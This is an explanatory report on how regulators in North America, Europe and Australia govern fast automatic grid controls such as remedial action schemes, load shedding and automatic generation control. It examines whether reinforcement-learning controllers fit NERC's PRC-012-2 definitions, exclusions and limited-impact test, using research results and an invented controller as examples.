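# Regulating remedial action schemes, automatic generation control and automatic load shedding

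## Grid controls that act in seconds, and who regulates them

An electric power grid relies on automatic controls that act faster than its operators can. A remedial action scheme (RAS) monitors particular lines or generators and responds to their loss with a planned action, such as tripping a power station. Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) disconnects customers in steps as the grid's frequency falls. Automatic generation control (AGC) adjusts generators from a control centre every few seconds to match supply to demand. Nobody approves each action as it happens, but regulators and grid companies decide in advance what the equipment may do and check afterwards what it did.

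The existing procedures for regulating these controls were designed for equipment that follows explicit rules an engineer can read. A learned controller has no such rules. Training on data or simulations determines how it responds to measurements. Whether the existing procedures could govern such a controller depends on what information each procedure requires about it, and on how much time the physics of the grid leaves for anyone to intervene.

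### Why losing a generator lowers the frequency

Alternating current runs at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and at 50 Hz in Europe and Australia. The turbines and generators in conventional power stations spin in step with that cycle, so all such machines on one grid turn together. Their spinning mass holds kinetic energy, which engineers call inertia. When a power station fails, customers keep drawing the same power, and this kinetic energy makes up the shortfall. The machines slow down as they lose energy, and the frequency falls with them.

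A short calculation gives the speed of the fall. Let E be the energy stored at the normal frequency f0. Kinetic energy varies with the square of speed, so at frequency f the machines hold E·(f/f0)². A power shortfall ΔP drains the store at the rate ΔP. Differentiating, and taking f close to f0, gives:

rate of change of frequency = ΔP · f0 / (2 · E), downwards

Suppose a 50 Hz grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1 GW of generation. Its frequency falls at 1 × 50 / (2 × 100), or 0.25 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it drops by 1 Hz in four seconds.

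*Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) works through a similar case at 60 Hz. One of thirty identical 1,000 MW generators fails, and the other 29 hold about 115 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy. The frequency falls at 0.26 Hz per second and after about two seconds reaches 59.5 Hz, where load shedding starts in most of the United States. Motors draw less power as they slow, which stretches the time to about 2.2 seconds. A loss of 2,000 MW would leave only about one second, and a loss of 500 MW more than six. The smaller loss leaves so much time because the drop in motor demand covers a large part of it.

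Wind farms, solar plants and batteries connect through power electronics and add nothing to E by default. ERCOT (2018), the Texas grid operator, warned that a very fast fall in frequency may leave too little time for the usual responses to stop it. Denholm and colleagues are less concerned, because the same electronics can respond many times faster than a steam valve. On either view, the outcome depends more on how controllers are programmed.

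### What acts, and how fast

The table runs roughly from fastest to slowest. Most of its times come from the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) by NERC, which writes North American reliability standards. The RAS times come from two American schemes. *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (2021) describes the first, which protects the grid around the Jim Bridger power plant in Wyoming. The second belongs to the utility Southern California Edison, and its required response time comes from an announcement by the supplier, GE.

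| Control | What it does | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Opens circuit breakers around a fault, such as a short circuit | Usually about a tenth of a second |
| Remedial action scheme | Trips generation or load after a specified event | Less than one cycle (17 milliseconds) at Jim Bridger; 50 milliseconds at Edison |
| Generator governor | Raises a generator's output as the local frequency falls | Starts within the first few seconds |
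| Under-frequency load shedding | Disconnects blocks of customers at set frequencies | Fractions of a second to seconds after the frequency reaches the trigger |
| Automatic generation control | Sends raise and lower signals from a control centre | New data every 2 to 6 seconds; effect over 1 to 10 minutes |
| Human operators | Call up reserves, switch lines and equipment | Minutes to hours |

Load-shedding relays act faster than governors, but only once the frequency falls to their trigger, so they serve as a backstop. Governors only stop the fall. AGC then returns the frequency to normal by calculating each area's imbalance in megawatts (its area control error) and adjusting generator output to cancel it.

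European texts call the governor-like response frequency containment reserve (FCR) and the centrally controlled one automatic frequency restoration reserve (aFRR). Under European rules, FCR must start within two seconds and may take thirty to reach full strength, according to FAU (2025), a German university's early note on that year's Iberian blackout. In the 50 Hz example above, the frequency would fall by half a hertz in those two seconds. The continental European grid stores far more energy than the grid in that example, so its frequency normally falls more slowly, but a region that breaks away from it loses this benefit.

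Remedial action schemes (RAS) exist partly to save money. *Making Full Use of Transmission Capacity* (Levitt, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for federal regulatory staff, describes a 1,000 MW customer at the end of two 500 MW lines. If one line fails, the other has to carry twice its limit. It would trip too, and other lines might follow. The utility can build a third line, so that any two can carry the whole load, or install a RAS that cuts 500 MW of the customer's demand the moment a line fails. The RAS is cheaper and quicker, but the grid is secure only while the scheme works. At Jim Bridger, if the scheme goes out of service for any reason, the plant has to reduce its output to 1,300 MW.

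No person could approve a relay trip, a RAS action, a governor's response or a load-shedding step in time. An operator could in theory approve a single AGC signal, but the signals go to many generators every few seconds, all day, so in practice operators supervise the program and can suspend it. People exercise judgement earlier, when they design a scheme and when they arm it, which means setting it to act if its trigger occurs. Even arming may be automatic. Zhang and Rodriguez, in *How SCE is Revolutionizing Grid Stability with Centralized Remedial Action Schemes (CRAS)*, explain that Edison's central controllers arm and disarm themselves using equations that engineers set beforehand.

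The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows the risk of relying on people for actions needed within seconds. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the first large loss of generation, 355 MW in Granada, came at 12:32:57. Rising voltage then caused more generators to disconnect, with losses of 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW at 12:33:17. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, every alternating-current line from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but operators switched them by hand. About 58% of that capacity was in use at 12:32, and the operators could not connect the rest in time.

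Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but failed to stop the collapse, because the schemes respond to low frequency and the problem was excess voltage. Shedding may even have raised the voltage further, since disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, and the panel found that lightly loaded lines were one cause of the voltage rise.

### Dependability and security

Dependability is the certainty that an automatic scheme operates when required, and security is the certainty that it does not operate inadvertently. Security here does not refer to protection against hackers. Both definitions come from NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (PRC-012-2), the standard that governs these schemes in North America.

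Reducing the chance that a control scheme misses a real event tends to raise the chance that it trips falsely, and vice versa. In an illustrative case, a single controller has a 1% chance of missing a real event and a 1% chance of sending a false trip signal on any given occasion. The scheme could then add a second or third controller, assuming that they fail independently.

| Arrangement | Fails to act when needed | Acts when not needed |
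|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1% | 1% |
| Two controllers, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two controllers, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three controllers, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two controllers, the designer has to choose which error to reduce. Adding a third reduces both errors but costs more. Edison uses this arrangement, with three processors in each central controller, and a relay trips only if at least two of them send the signal. Edison also runs two complete copies of the system in parallel, which guards against a failure to act.

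Voting gives much less protection when the errors are not independent. Three processors running the same faulty logic will give the same wrong answer, as would three copies of one faulty trained network. Networks trained separately on the same data would probably make some of the same mistakes.

NERC mentions that a scheme can also be made more dependable by tripping more than necessary. Suppose a scheme has to shed 500 MW, and its owner arms six blocks of 100 MW. If one block fails to trip, the scheme still sheds enough, but a false operation sheds 600 MW instead of 500. Demand in those blocks may also grow over the years, until a false operation does more damage than the designers allowed for.

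Trigger settings involve the same trade-off. In the example Denholm and colleagues use, lowering the first load-shedding step from 59.5 to 59.3 Hz gives governors about 1.3 seconds longer to stop the fall in frequency, so fewer customers lose power needlessly. But if the governors cannot stop it, shedding starts later and at a lower frequency.

### Who writes, approves and enforces the rules

Under section 215 of the U.S. Federal Power Act, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviews and approves them. NERC enforces the standards under FERC's oversight, though FERC may also enforce them on its own. Six regional entities across North America share monitoring and enforcement with NERC. FERC has no authority outside the United States, and Canadian authorities decide which NERC standards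 to adopt.

This can be slow. According to FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), the commission approved 83 of 107 proposed standards in 2007 but held back three on remedial schemes. Those three relied on review procedures that the regions were to supply, and NERC had not filed any. FERC approved a single continent-wide replacement, PRC-012-2, in September 2017, and NERC's plan gave the industry another three years before it took effect. PRC-012-2 was still the governing standard when Levitt and colleagues briefed FERC's staff in June 2026.

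Other North American bodies apply the standards day to day. Balancing authorities use AGC to match supply to demand within their areas. Reliability coordinators oversee the balancing authorities and the wider grid. They also make the final decision on whether a new RAS may enter service. NERC gave them that role because they have the widest view of the grid and are less likely than the other parties to have a stake in the scheme. Planning coordinators, who study the grid with computer models, re-evaluate each RAS at least every five years.

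In the European Union, the European Commission adopts the main technical rules as binding regulations. ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's transmission grids, usually helps draft them, and ACER, the EU agency for cooperation among energy regulators, reviews the drafts. Under the regulations, transmission system operators propose many of the methods. National regulators approve those proposals, or ACER does where a method covers the whole Union. National authorities enforce the regulations.

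The inquiry into the Iberian blackout followed the same division. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that an EU regulation on system operation required a panel of grid operators, national regulators and ACER staff to find the causes and recommend remedies. The panel left liability to the authorities in each country. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, reports that the panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish generating and distribution companies, and that some data was still missing when the panel published its factual account.

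In Australia, the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) both writes and approves the National Electricity Rules, which cover the connected grid of the eastern and southern states. It makes rules mostly in response to requests from others. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the system and determines the technical limits for operating it securely. AEMC's *Essential System Services (ESS)* (2025) sets out the duties of the remaining parties. The Reliability Panel sets the frequency standard that AEMO has to meet, and it can designate certain rare events for special protection. Network companies must carry out load shedding and emergency frequency control schemes in coordination with AEMO. A separate body, the Australian Energy Regulator (AER), enforces the rules. It monitors compliance and can take companies to court.

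### Approving a design, testing a device, scoring results

Across all these jurisdictions, regulators judge automatic controls in one of three ways, or in some combination of them.

Regulators can approve a design before it enters service, and PRC-012-2 is the model case. The owner of a new remedial action scheme (RAS) submits its logic, settings and supporting studies, and the reliability coordinator has four months to review them unless the two agree on another schedule. The review checklist includes whether the logic correctly links the scheme's actions to the events that should cause them. A reviewer can check this by reading the logic of a conventional scheme, but a learned controller may have no logic that a reviewer can usefully read.

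A device can be tested by feeding it known conditions and comparing its response with the expected one. European grid operators do this with power plants and batteries whose owners want to sell reserves. The tester does not have to understand the software, which helps with learned controllers, but a test covers only the conditions that somebody chose. If a relay follows a simple threshold rule, a few tests on either side of the threshold reveal most of its behaviour. A few tests reveal much less about a trained controller, because its response between two tested points could be almost anything.

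Regulators can also judge a control by its results instead of prescribing its design. NERC judges AGC by statistics on how well each balancing authority controls its imbalance. Texas RE's regional standard *BAL-001-TRE-3* requires the balancing authority to calculate a twelve-month rolling average of each generating unit's response to frequency disturbances. Since June 2025, Australia has paid plants whose output helps steady the frequency and charged those whose output disturbs it.

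Scoring does not depend on what is inside the controller, so it could apply to a learned controller right away. It works for AGC because AGC acts thousands of times a day and a single poor signal does little harm. A load-shedding scheme may sit idle for years and then have to work within a second, so customers would already have lost power by the time there was a record to score.

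## Learned controllers: what has been built and tested

A conventional under-voltage relay might follow a single rule: if the voltage stays below 90% of normal for half a second, disconnect one block of customers. One engineer chooses the two numbers and another can check them. A remedial action scheme often uses a logic table, which lists events and the action for each. A learned controller replaces the rule or the table with a neural network, a formula that turns measurements into an action using thousands of adjustable numbers (weights). Training sets these weights, so no engineer chooses them by hand.

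### How training produces a controller

Most of the published work uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. Trial and error on a live grid would black out customers, so the program practises on a simulator. Each practice run, or episode, starts from some state of the grid and usually includes a fault. At every time step t the program reads the measurements s and picks an action a, such as how much load to shed. The simulator works out what happens next, and a reward function r scores it. Hossain, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the aim as finding the weights θ that maximise

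J(θ) = E[ Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) ], with a_t = π_θ(s_t)

Here π_θ is the policy, the network that picks the action. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is an average over the starting conditions used in training.

Training maximises average reward, so the reward function determines how much failure is acceptable. Suppose it deducts one point for each megawatt shed and 1,000 points for a voltage collapse. A policy that always sheds 100 MW and lets the voltage collapse in 2% of cases scores −120 on average. One that always sheds 115 MW and prevents every collapse scores −115, so training selects the second. With a collapse penalty of 500 points, the first policy would score −110 and be selected instead. The designers would then have accepted a 2% failure rate, perhaps without noticing. A reviewer would have to ask for the reward function to find this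 out.

A controller can also learn by imitation, copying the decisions of an expert or an existing program. Hossain's team, mostly at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used imitation only to give the policy a reasonable starting point, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

Training a controller requires many detailed grid simulations, which are slow. Hossain and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network to predict the simulator's output, and trained the controller mostly on those predictions. On a standard test grid with 300 buses (points where lines, generators or customers connect), this cut the number of simulator samples by 97.5% and the training time by 87.7%. But small prediction errors build up from step to step, and the policy can become much worse if training reaches conditions outside the second network's training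 data. To counter this, the team collected fresh simulator runs during training and updated the second network with them. Anyone reviewing such a controller has to check how well the simulator matches the real grid and how well the second network matches the simulator.

After training, engineers can freeze the controller's weights or let it keep learning in service. A frozen controller normally takes the same action when given the same measurements, which makes tests repeatable.

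### Load shedding at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory

By 2022 researchers had published at least eleven studies of reinforcement learning for emergency grid control, according to the survey by Hossain and colleagues. All eleven dealt with load shedding, eight to support voltage and three to support frequency.

The largest effort was HADREC, which PNNL led from August 2019 to November 2022 with federal research money. Its partners were Google, the software company V&R Energy and PacifiCorp, the utility that upgraded the Jim Bridger scheme. According to PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), the motive was that operators generally set up emergency actions at least a day ahead and for the worst case, so the actions are often larger than actual conditions require.

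HADREC's main test problem was slow voltage recovery. A short circuit pulls the voltage down, which makes motors such as those in air conditioners stall. Stalled motors draw heavy current, which keeps the voltage low even after the short circuit has cleared. Disconnecting some customers lets the voltage recover.

In *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control*, Huang (2023) set the goal of reaching a decision in under five seconds on a grid of more than 20,000 buses. On the 300-bus grid, the controller read 154 voltages and 46 load levels, and at each step it could shed up to 20% of the load at each of 46 substations. Even one layer of weights linking every input to every output would contain 9,200 numbers, whereas the relay has two. The learned controller found a solution in 0.7 seconds, compared with 63.3 seconds for model-predictive control,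 a conventional method that simulates ahead and optimises afresh for each event. None of the test scenarios had appeared in training.

One version of the controller could also adapt to changed grid conditions in about five minutes. A search program adjusted a short list of extra inputs that described the current situation, while the controller's weights stayed fixed. Because the behaviour can change even when the weights don't, an owner who promises a "fixed" controller should say whether that means the weights or the behaviour.

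*Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result. On a synthetic grid of more than 3,000 buses modelled on Texas, the learned controller shed 26% less load on average than the existing rule-based method and outperformed it in 99.7% of scenarios. The controller was trained on 14,000 simulated 0.1-second faults at 140 locations. The 56,000 test scenarios covered faults lasting from 0.08 to 0.4 seconds at twice as many locations.

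This is good evidence that a learned controller can handle faults that were not in its training, since a fault four times as long is much harsher. It is weaker evidence about a real grid, because the same grid model supplied both the training and the test scenarios, and a mistake in how it represents motors would affect both and go undetected. In the remaining 0.3% of scenarios, about 170, the old rules did at least as well. Someone deciding whether to approve the controller would want to see the worst of those before the average.

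PacifiCorp supplied its grid model and about a thousand snapshots of real operating conditions for a further test, which included tripping generators to keep the rest synchronized. PNNL reports about 20% faster response and 70% less generation tripped than with present industry practice. Huang describes one case in which the learned controller tripped one generator, losing 300 MW, while conventional protection tripped eight and lost 1,000 MW. That reduction is exactly 70%, so PNNL's 70% figure may be based on this one case.

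The team built a hybrid controller that switches between the learned policy and conventional rules depending on grid conditions, and tested it on 110 base cases, including 20 extreme faults. It also connected the software to a commercial monitoring tool from V&R Energy. The code is public, but PNNL lists no follow-on funding.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Later papers cover actions other than load shedding, mostly on smaller grids. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) describes a controller that sets generator output during a cascade, in which one failure overloads other equipment and causes further failures. The researchers trained one neural network for each of two test grids over 300 episodes, then ran each network for another 1,000. The win rate is the share of runs in which the grid survived the cascade.

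| Strategy | Win rate, 14 buses | Win rate, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Every generator at half output | 85.6% | 97.0% |
| Every generator at full output | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| Random output | 52.0% | 51.7% |

On the larger grid, the trained network succeeded in eight more runs per thousand than a one-line rule. If the rule was also tested in 1,000 runs, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The learned method works on both grids, whereas running at full output works on one and fails badly on the other. But an engineer could test both simple rules and pick the better one for each grid. The test episodes came from the same simulated environment as the training episodes, so they give little evidence about unfamiliar conditions.

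*Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration* (2026) concerns a slower task, restoring local networks after storms. On a 13-bus network, the learned dispatcher left a median of 18 MWh of demand unserved, against 19 MWh for a conventional optimiser and 24 MWh for a neural network trained by imitation. It decided in 6 milliseconds, while the optimiser needed about 12 seconds. That difference would be decisive for load shedding, but it matters less here because restoring critical customers took well over an hour with either method. The wider test used 300 scenarios, some outside the training range, but a median over all of them does not show how the dispatcher performed on the unfamiliar ones.

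The choice of training scenarios can be fairly arbitrary. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) trained its controller on random swings in demand, with at most one large jump per load in each episode. It chose the size of the swings by trial because representative real data was not available. It also drew the swings for each load independently, but on a real grid a heat wave raises demand almost everywhere at once, which is when voltage problems are most likely.

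*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) finds that learned policies for rerouting power and adjusting generators do well in normal conditions but often break down after rare contingencies or on grid layouts absent from training. It proposes adding a separate safety filter to screen the controller's actions. The Texas result shows that such breakdowns can be avoided when training covers enough of the right conditions. An owner would still have to demonstrate this for each grid, because a good score on another grid would not be sufficient evidence.

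There is less to report on automatic generation control (AGC). Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, list it among the tasks for which researchers have studied reinforcement learning. They also mention machine-learning software that detects cyberattacks on AGC in near real time and explains them in words. Such software monitors AGC but does not change the dispatch signals.

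### What runs on real grids

In North America, learned models on the high-voltage grid mainly forecast, detect and advise. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that forecast battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers. Another tool, still in development, looks for faulty data behind odd market prices. ERCOT suggests that language models could eventually recommend load shedding to operators in an emergency. It attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining how the models reach their results.

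Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE, one of NERC's six regional entities, also says that AI is a tool and does not replace engineers or operators. In Dziho's process, a model produces a prediction and an operator reviews it before anyone makes a decision. A small demonstration in the same talk shows why the review matters. A model trained to flag buses at risk of voltage trouble got 84% of cases right but missed 5 of the 21 that were at risk. An operator who knows the model's limits might still find it useful, but a protection scheme triggered by it would fail to act about one time in four when a bus was at risk.

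National laboratories are also building software to assist grid operators. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi presents software that sorts alarms and gives operators real-time guidance. Stewart and colleagues report that California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that helps staff work through outage reports.

Some learned systems act on their predictions. Stewart and colleagues describe one at Entergy Louisiana that uses smart-meter data to predict which local transformers are close to failing, then reroutes power or sends a crew. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages. But it runs on a distribution network, where a wrong action would normally affect only a neighbourhood. Stewart and colleagues write that the industry remains cautious about fully autonomous control because of safety.

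Regulators are also watching the advisory uses. In September 2026, Utility Dive (2026) reported on a New York audit of how utilities use AI, which cited the risk of a "growing dependency" on it.

*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists what control-room staff require before they accept a new tool. One requirement is that they can take over manually if it malfunctions. They can do this with a forecasting tool, but if a controller sheds load within a second or two, they can only switch it off beforehand or restore customers afterwards. The uses HADREC was designed for therefore lack the safeguard that makes today's advisory uses acceptable.

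### Do learned controllers need rules of their own?

One position is that existing standards are enough, because they regulate what equipment does, not how it is built. A scheme that detects a grid condition and sheds load is a remedial action scheme whether a logic table or a neural network makes the decision, and its owner would still need the reliability coordinator's approval. Dziho comes close to this position by advising companies to fit AI into NERC's existing framework, including its cybersecurity standards. A practical argument for it is that PRC-012-2, the standard for remedial schemes, took ten years to arrive, so a rule written around today's neural networks could be out of date before it took effect. Special rules would also need a legal definition of "learned", and vendors would have a reason to design around it.

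The opposing view is that the current standards do not require the right information. Latitude Media's *The promise and peril of AI for the grid* argues that no existing standard or framework for controlling AI fits the way grid operators work. The logic review in PRC-012-2 is one example, because it assumes that a person can read the logic. The standard does not require the owner to provide the reward function or a list of training scenarios, though the experiments above suggest that both can determine how the controller fails.

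Stewart and colleagues agree with part of each position. They find no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and expect standards to lag behind adoption. But they propose an engineering remedy, which is to combine AI with fallback and manual modes for high-consequence actions such as autonomous protection.

Both sides would require a review before a learned controller enters service, and the existing standards already specify who reviews it and when. The two sides disagree about whether particular requirements still mean anything when the logic is a trained network. If a requirement still applies, a new rule would only duplicate it, but if it has lost its meaning, calling the standard technology-neutral does not give the reviewer anything to check.

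### An invented controller

The following controller does not exist, but it is close enough to the HADREC designs to show what each requirement would involve in practice.

A utility serves a city that imports most of its power over a few long lines. If two of them fail on a hot afternoon, the city's voltage can collapse within seconds. The utility's present scheme uses a logic table. When two named lines trip while imports are above a set level, the scheme sheds 400 MW at twelve substations, equivalent to 200,000 homes at 2 kW each.

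The utility wants to replace the table with a learned controller at its control centre. The controller would read the voltage at 60 buses and the demand at the twelve substations ten times a second. It would choose how much load, if any, to shed at each substation, up to 400 MW in total, and open the circuit breakers without operator approval. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on 20,000 simulated faults, tested it on 50,000 others and froze the weights.

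A learned controller might shed 150 MW in a mild case where the table would shed 400 MW, and it might prevent a blackout in the city after a combination of failures that the table does not list. It might also shed 400 MW on an ordinary afternoon because of a voltage pattern that nobody thought to simulate.

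## Deciding whether a scheme is a remedial action scheme, and how much harm it could do

Before installing the controller described above, the utility would have to determine whether the controller is a remedial action scheme (RAS), which would need approval under PRC-012-2. It would also have to determine how much harm the controller could do, because the standard has lighter requirements for schemes that cannot endanger the wider grid.

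Owners initially classify their own schemes, and a mistake can be expensive. NERC treats putting a RAS into service without submitting it for review as a severe violation, with no lesser grade for that breach.

### The definition

NERC defines a remedial action scheme (RAS) as a scheme designed to detect predetermined system conditions and automatically take corrective action, such as tripping or adjusting generation, disconnecting load or reconfiguring the grid. A RAS is typically used to keep the grid stable, keep voltages and power flows acceptable, or limit cascading outages.

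The previous definition was vaguer and had only three exclusions. Read literally, it covered ordinary voltage regulators, whose owners would then have had to meet the rules on component failure. Regions also disagreed on which schemes to count, so their figures are hard to compare. The regional figures for 2011 in NERC's *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013) add up to 462 schemes, including 192 in the western region, 117 in the northeastern region and 6 in the Southwest Power Pool.

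NERC kept the definition broad and added a list of fourteen exclusions. According to FERC's *Revisions to Emergency Operations Reliability Standards* (2015), which approved the change, NERC thought a narrow definition might miss schemes it ought to cover. Some utilities doubted that the list could ever be complete. Colorado Springs Utilities predicted that there would always be "just one more exception" (NERC, 2014). In an earlier round of comments, a group from the Midwest had suggested combining a definition with a study of each scheme's effect on the grid (NERC, 2014).

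NERC's *"Remedial Action Scheme" Definition Development* (2014) explains that the drafting team rejected a screening study because such studies take a lot of work and their results depend on assumptions that vary from one company to another. As a result, a new kind of controller that meets the definition is a RAS unless an exclusion applies.

The same team dropped the name "special protection system" because regions were using two names for the same thing. The old name also suggested that these schemes were a subset of "protection systems", which NERC defines separately as relays and their supporting equipment. A RAS can include that equipment, but it can include other devices too, such as programmable logic controllers. The old term has had the same definition as RAS since April 2017.

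European law still uses the older term, "special protection scheme". The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires a grid operator that uses one to consider, when designing it, what would happen if it malfunctioned, and to coordinate it with neighbouring operators. It also requires neighbouring operators to exchange the protection settings of lines whose loss could affect each other's grids.

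### The exclusions and their limits

An owner who thinks a scheme meets the definition then checks it against the exclusions. The table lists those that matter most here, with NERC's reasons.

| Not a RAS by itself | Reason | Where the exclusion stops |
|---|---|---|
| Relays that detect a fault and isolate the faulty equipment | This is ordinary protection | A scheme that also takes wider corrective action |
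| Under-frequency and undervoltage load shedding by distributed relays | Other NERC standards cover it | Undervoltage shedding under central control is a RAS |
| Schemes that disconnect a piece of equipment to save it from damage, such as overheating | They protect only that equipment | Tripping a different piece of equipment, even in the same substation, is a RAS |
| Anti-islanding schemes, which protect customers in an area cut off with too little suitable generation | The area has already separated, so the action cannot affect the main grid | |
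| Automatic sequences that an operator starts by hand | The operator makes the decision and can carry out the steps manually if the sequence fails | Arming a scheme that then waits for its trigger does not count as starting it |
| Remote switching of reactors and capacitors to regulate voltage | It works in all conditions and does not respond to particular ones | |
| Generator controls, including automatic generation control (AGC) | Industry practice | The same control-centre software is part of a RAS if it also acts on predetermined conditions |

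The exclusion for operator-started sequences is narrower than some utilities wanted. The southeastern region had excluded any automated action that an operator could perform "in a reasonable amount of time". NERC's technical committees rejected such a general exclusion in 2013 because they could not define it in measurable terms. They also wanted planners to know about any automation that could affect the grid, even if its owner had installed it only for convenience.

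NERC's only stated reason for excluding AGC is industry practice. The exclusion is defined by function, so it would also cover AGC run by a neural network. Such a controller could go into service without a PRC-012-2 review, even if its behaviour were unfamiliar.

### The limited impact test

A RAS has limited impact if neither a false operation nor a failure to operate could cause or contribute to any of the following on the main grid: cascading, uncontrolled separation, instability, voltage collapse or power swings that do not die away acceptably. The owner proposes the limited-impact designation with supporting studies, and the reliability coordinator decides.

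The designation exempts a scheme from two tests of what happens when a single component fails. It also raises the maximum interval between functional tests from six years to twelve. The owner still needs approval before the scheme enters service and must analyse its operations and failures.

Two regions already had similar classes. In the west, a RAS was a Local Area Protection Scheme if its failure to operate would violate no planning criteria and would lose less than 300 MW of load and less than 1,000 MW of generation. In the northeast, a scheme was Type III if neither a misoperation nor a failure to operate would have a significant adverse impact outside the local area. "Local area" in that definition means an electrically confined part of the grid, which can cover a large geographic area.

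NERC recognises a scheme in either class as limited impact if it was in service and had completed regional review before PRC-012-2 took effect. New schemes have to pass the limited impact test. The western class is based only on the effects of a failure to operate, so an older scheme could be designated limited impact even though a false operation would be dangerous. The planning coordinator's five-yearly evaluation covers both kinds of error and should identify any such scheme.

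Owners in the Northeast must also meet regional design criteria. Members of the regional body approved the latest revision in October 2025, according to *Summary of Changes to NPCC Regional Reliability Reference Directory # 7* (2025), published by Ontario's grid operator, IESO.

In 2013, NERC's committees proposed numerical limits that would apply in every region. A scheme would have a significant impact if an error could cause the loss of 300 MW of load, or of more generation than the largest single source on its interconnection. Loss of synchronism between large parts of the grid, or growing oscillations, would also have counted. The committees argued that these limits would avoid both detailed studies and disputes about what is "local". The final test in PRC-012-2 has no megawatt figures, which makes it harder to apply consistently but lets a coordinator treat a 250 MW loss as harmless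 on a strong grid and serious on a weak one.

Australia's market operator, AEMO, grades schemes more finely. Its *Draft Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022) gives each scheme a consequence rating, which determines how much modelling the scheme needs.

### What FERC asked in Order No. 837

Before approving PRC-012-2 in 2017, FERC asked whether NERC should add "limited impact" to its glossary. The federal utility Bonneville and the transmission company ITC wanted it added. Bonneville complained that the standard's footnote on the term only repeated the requirement and did not explain how limited impact schemes differ from others. It proposed that a limited impact scheme should affect only a local area defined by the scheme's owner, and no part of the main grid that belongs to a neighbouring company.

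NERC and an industry association, the Edison Electric Institute, replied that schemes differ too much for a common definition. FERC agreed and noted that only one standard uses the term, but left open the possibility of reconsidering if that changes. Bonneville was right that the test leaves a lot to judgement, but its definition would have let owners set the boundary of the area that counts, and a harmless scheme close to a neighbour's lines could have failed it.

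FERC also confirmed in the order that the designation does not weaken the separate standard for transmission planning, TPL-001-4. For certain contingencies, that standard allows no more than 75 MW of load loss, not counting customers whom the fault itself cuts off. A scheme that sheds 100 MW might therefore qualify as limited impact and still put its owner in breach of the planning standard. Some grid operators asked FERC to confirm that planners may assume every RAS works correctly, but FERC declined to interpret TPL-001-4 in that proceeding.

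### Generation rejection for an overloaded line

NERC mentions generation rejection (deliberately tripping generators) as a possible limited impact scheme. Suppose a group of power stations sends 900 MW to the main grid over two lines, each rated at 700 MW. If one line trips, the other has to carry all 900 MW. An automatic scheme detects the loss and trips a 200 MW generator, which brings the remaining line back to its rating.

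This scheme is a remedial action scheme (RAS) because it detects a predetermined event and trips generation to keep power flows acceptable. The exclusion for equipment protection does not apply, because the scheme disconnects a generator to protect a line. It would apply if the scheme disconnected the overloaded line instead.

To show limited impact, the owner first has to study a false operation, in which the grid loses 200 MW with both lines still in service. The studies should show that frequency and voltage remain stable. The owner then studies a failure to operate, which leaves 900 MW on a 700 MW line.

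Exceeding the line's rating does not rule out the designation, but the owner has to show that the overload does no harm outside the area the original fault affects. If the second line trips as well, the main grid loses all 900 MW, so the studies should cover that loss too. If there were other lines in parallel, the power would move onto them and might overload them as well. The scheme's failure could then contribute to a cascade, and the coordinator would have to refuse the designation.

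### Undervoltage load shedding under central control

A utility can shed load at low voltage with relays that each measure the voltage at their own substation and disconnect customers there, or with a central controller that receives the measurements and chooses which substations to disconnect. Only the central version is a remedial action scheme (RAS), even if both disconnect the same customers for the same purpose.

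NERC explains that central schemes resemble a RAS in design and characteristics. A separate standard, PRC-010, covers the distributed version. NERC asked FERC to approve the two definitions together so that central schemes would not be left out of both.

A central scheme can still have limited impact. NERC gives the example of a scheme that protects a contained area, identified in advance by studies, against voltage collapse. This example is hard to reconcile with the test for limited impact, because the scheme's failure could cause the collapse it exists to prevent. The example makes sense only if a collapse inside the contained area does not count as a collapse of the main grid, so an owner relying on it has to show that the collapse would stay inside the area.

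### Classifying the learned controller

The invented controller is centrally controlled undervoltage load shedding and therefore a RAS, even with a neural network in place of the logic table. NERC states that the classification does not depend on the hardware or platform. NERC was discussing control-centre software, but the same reasoning applies to learned controllers.

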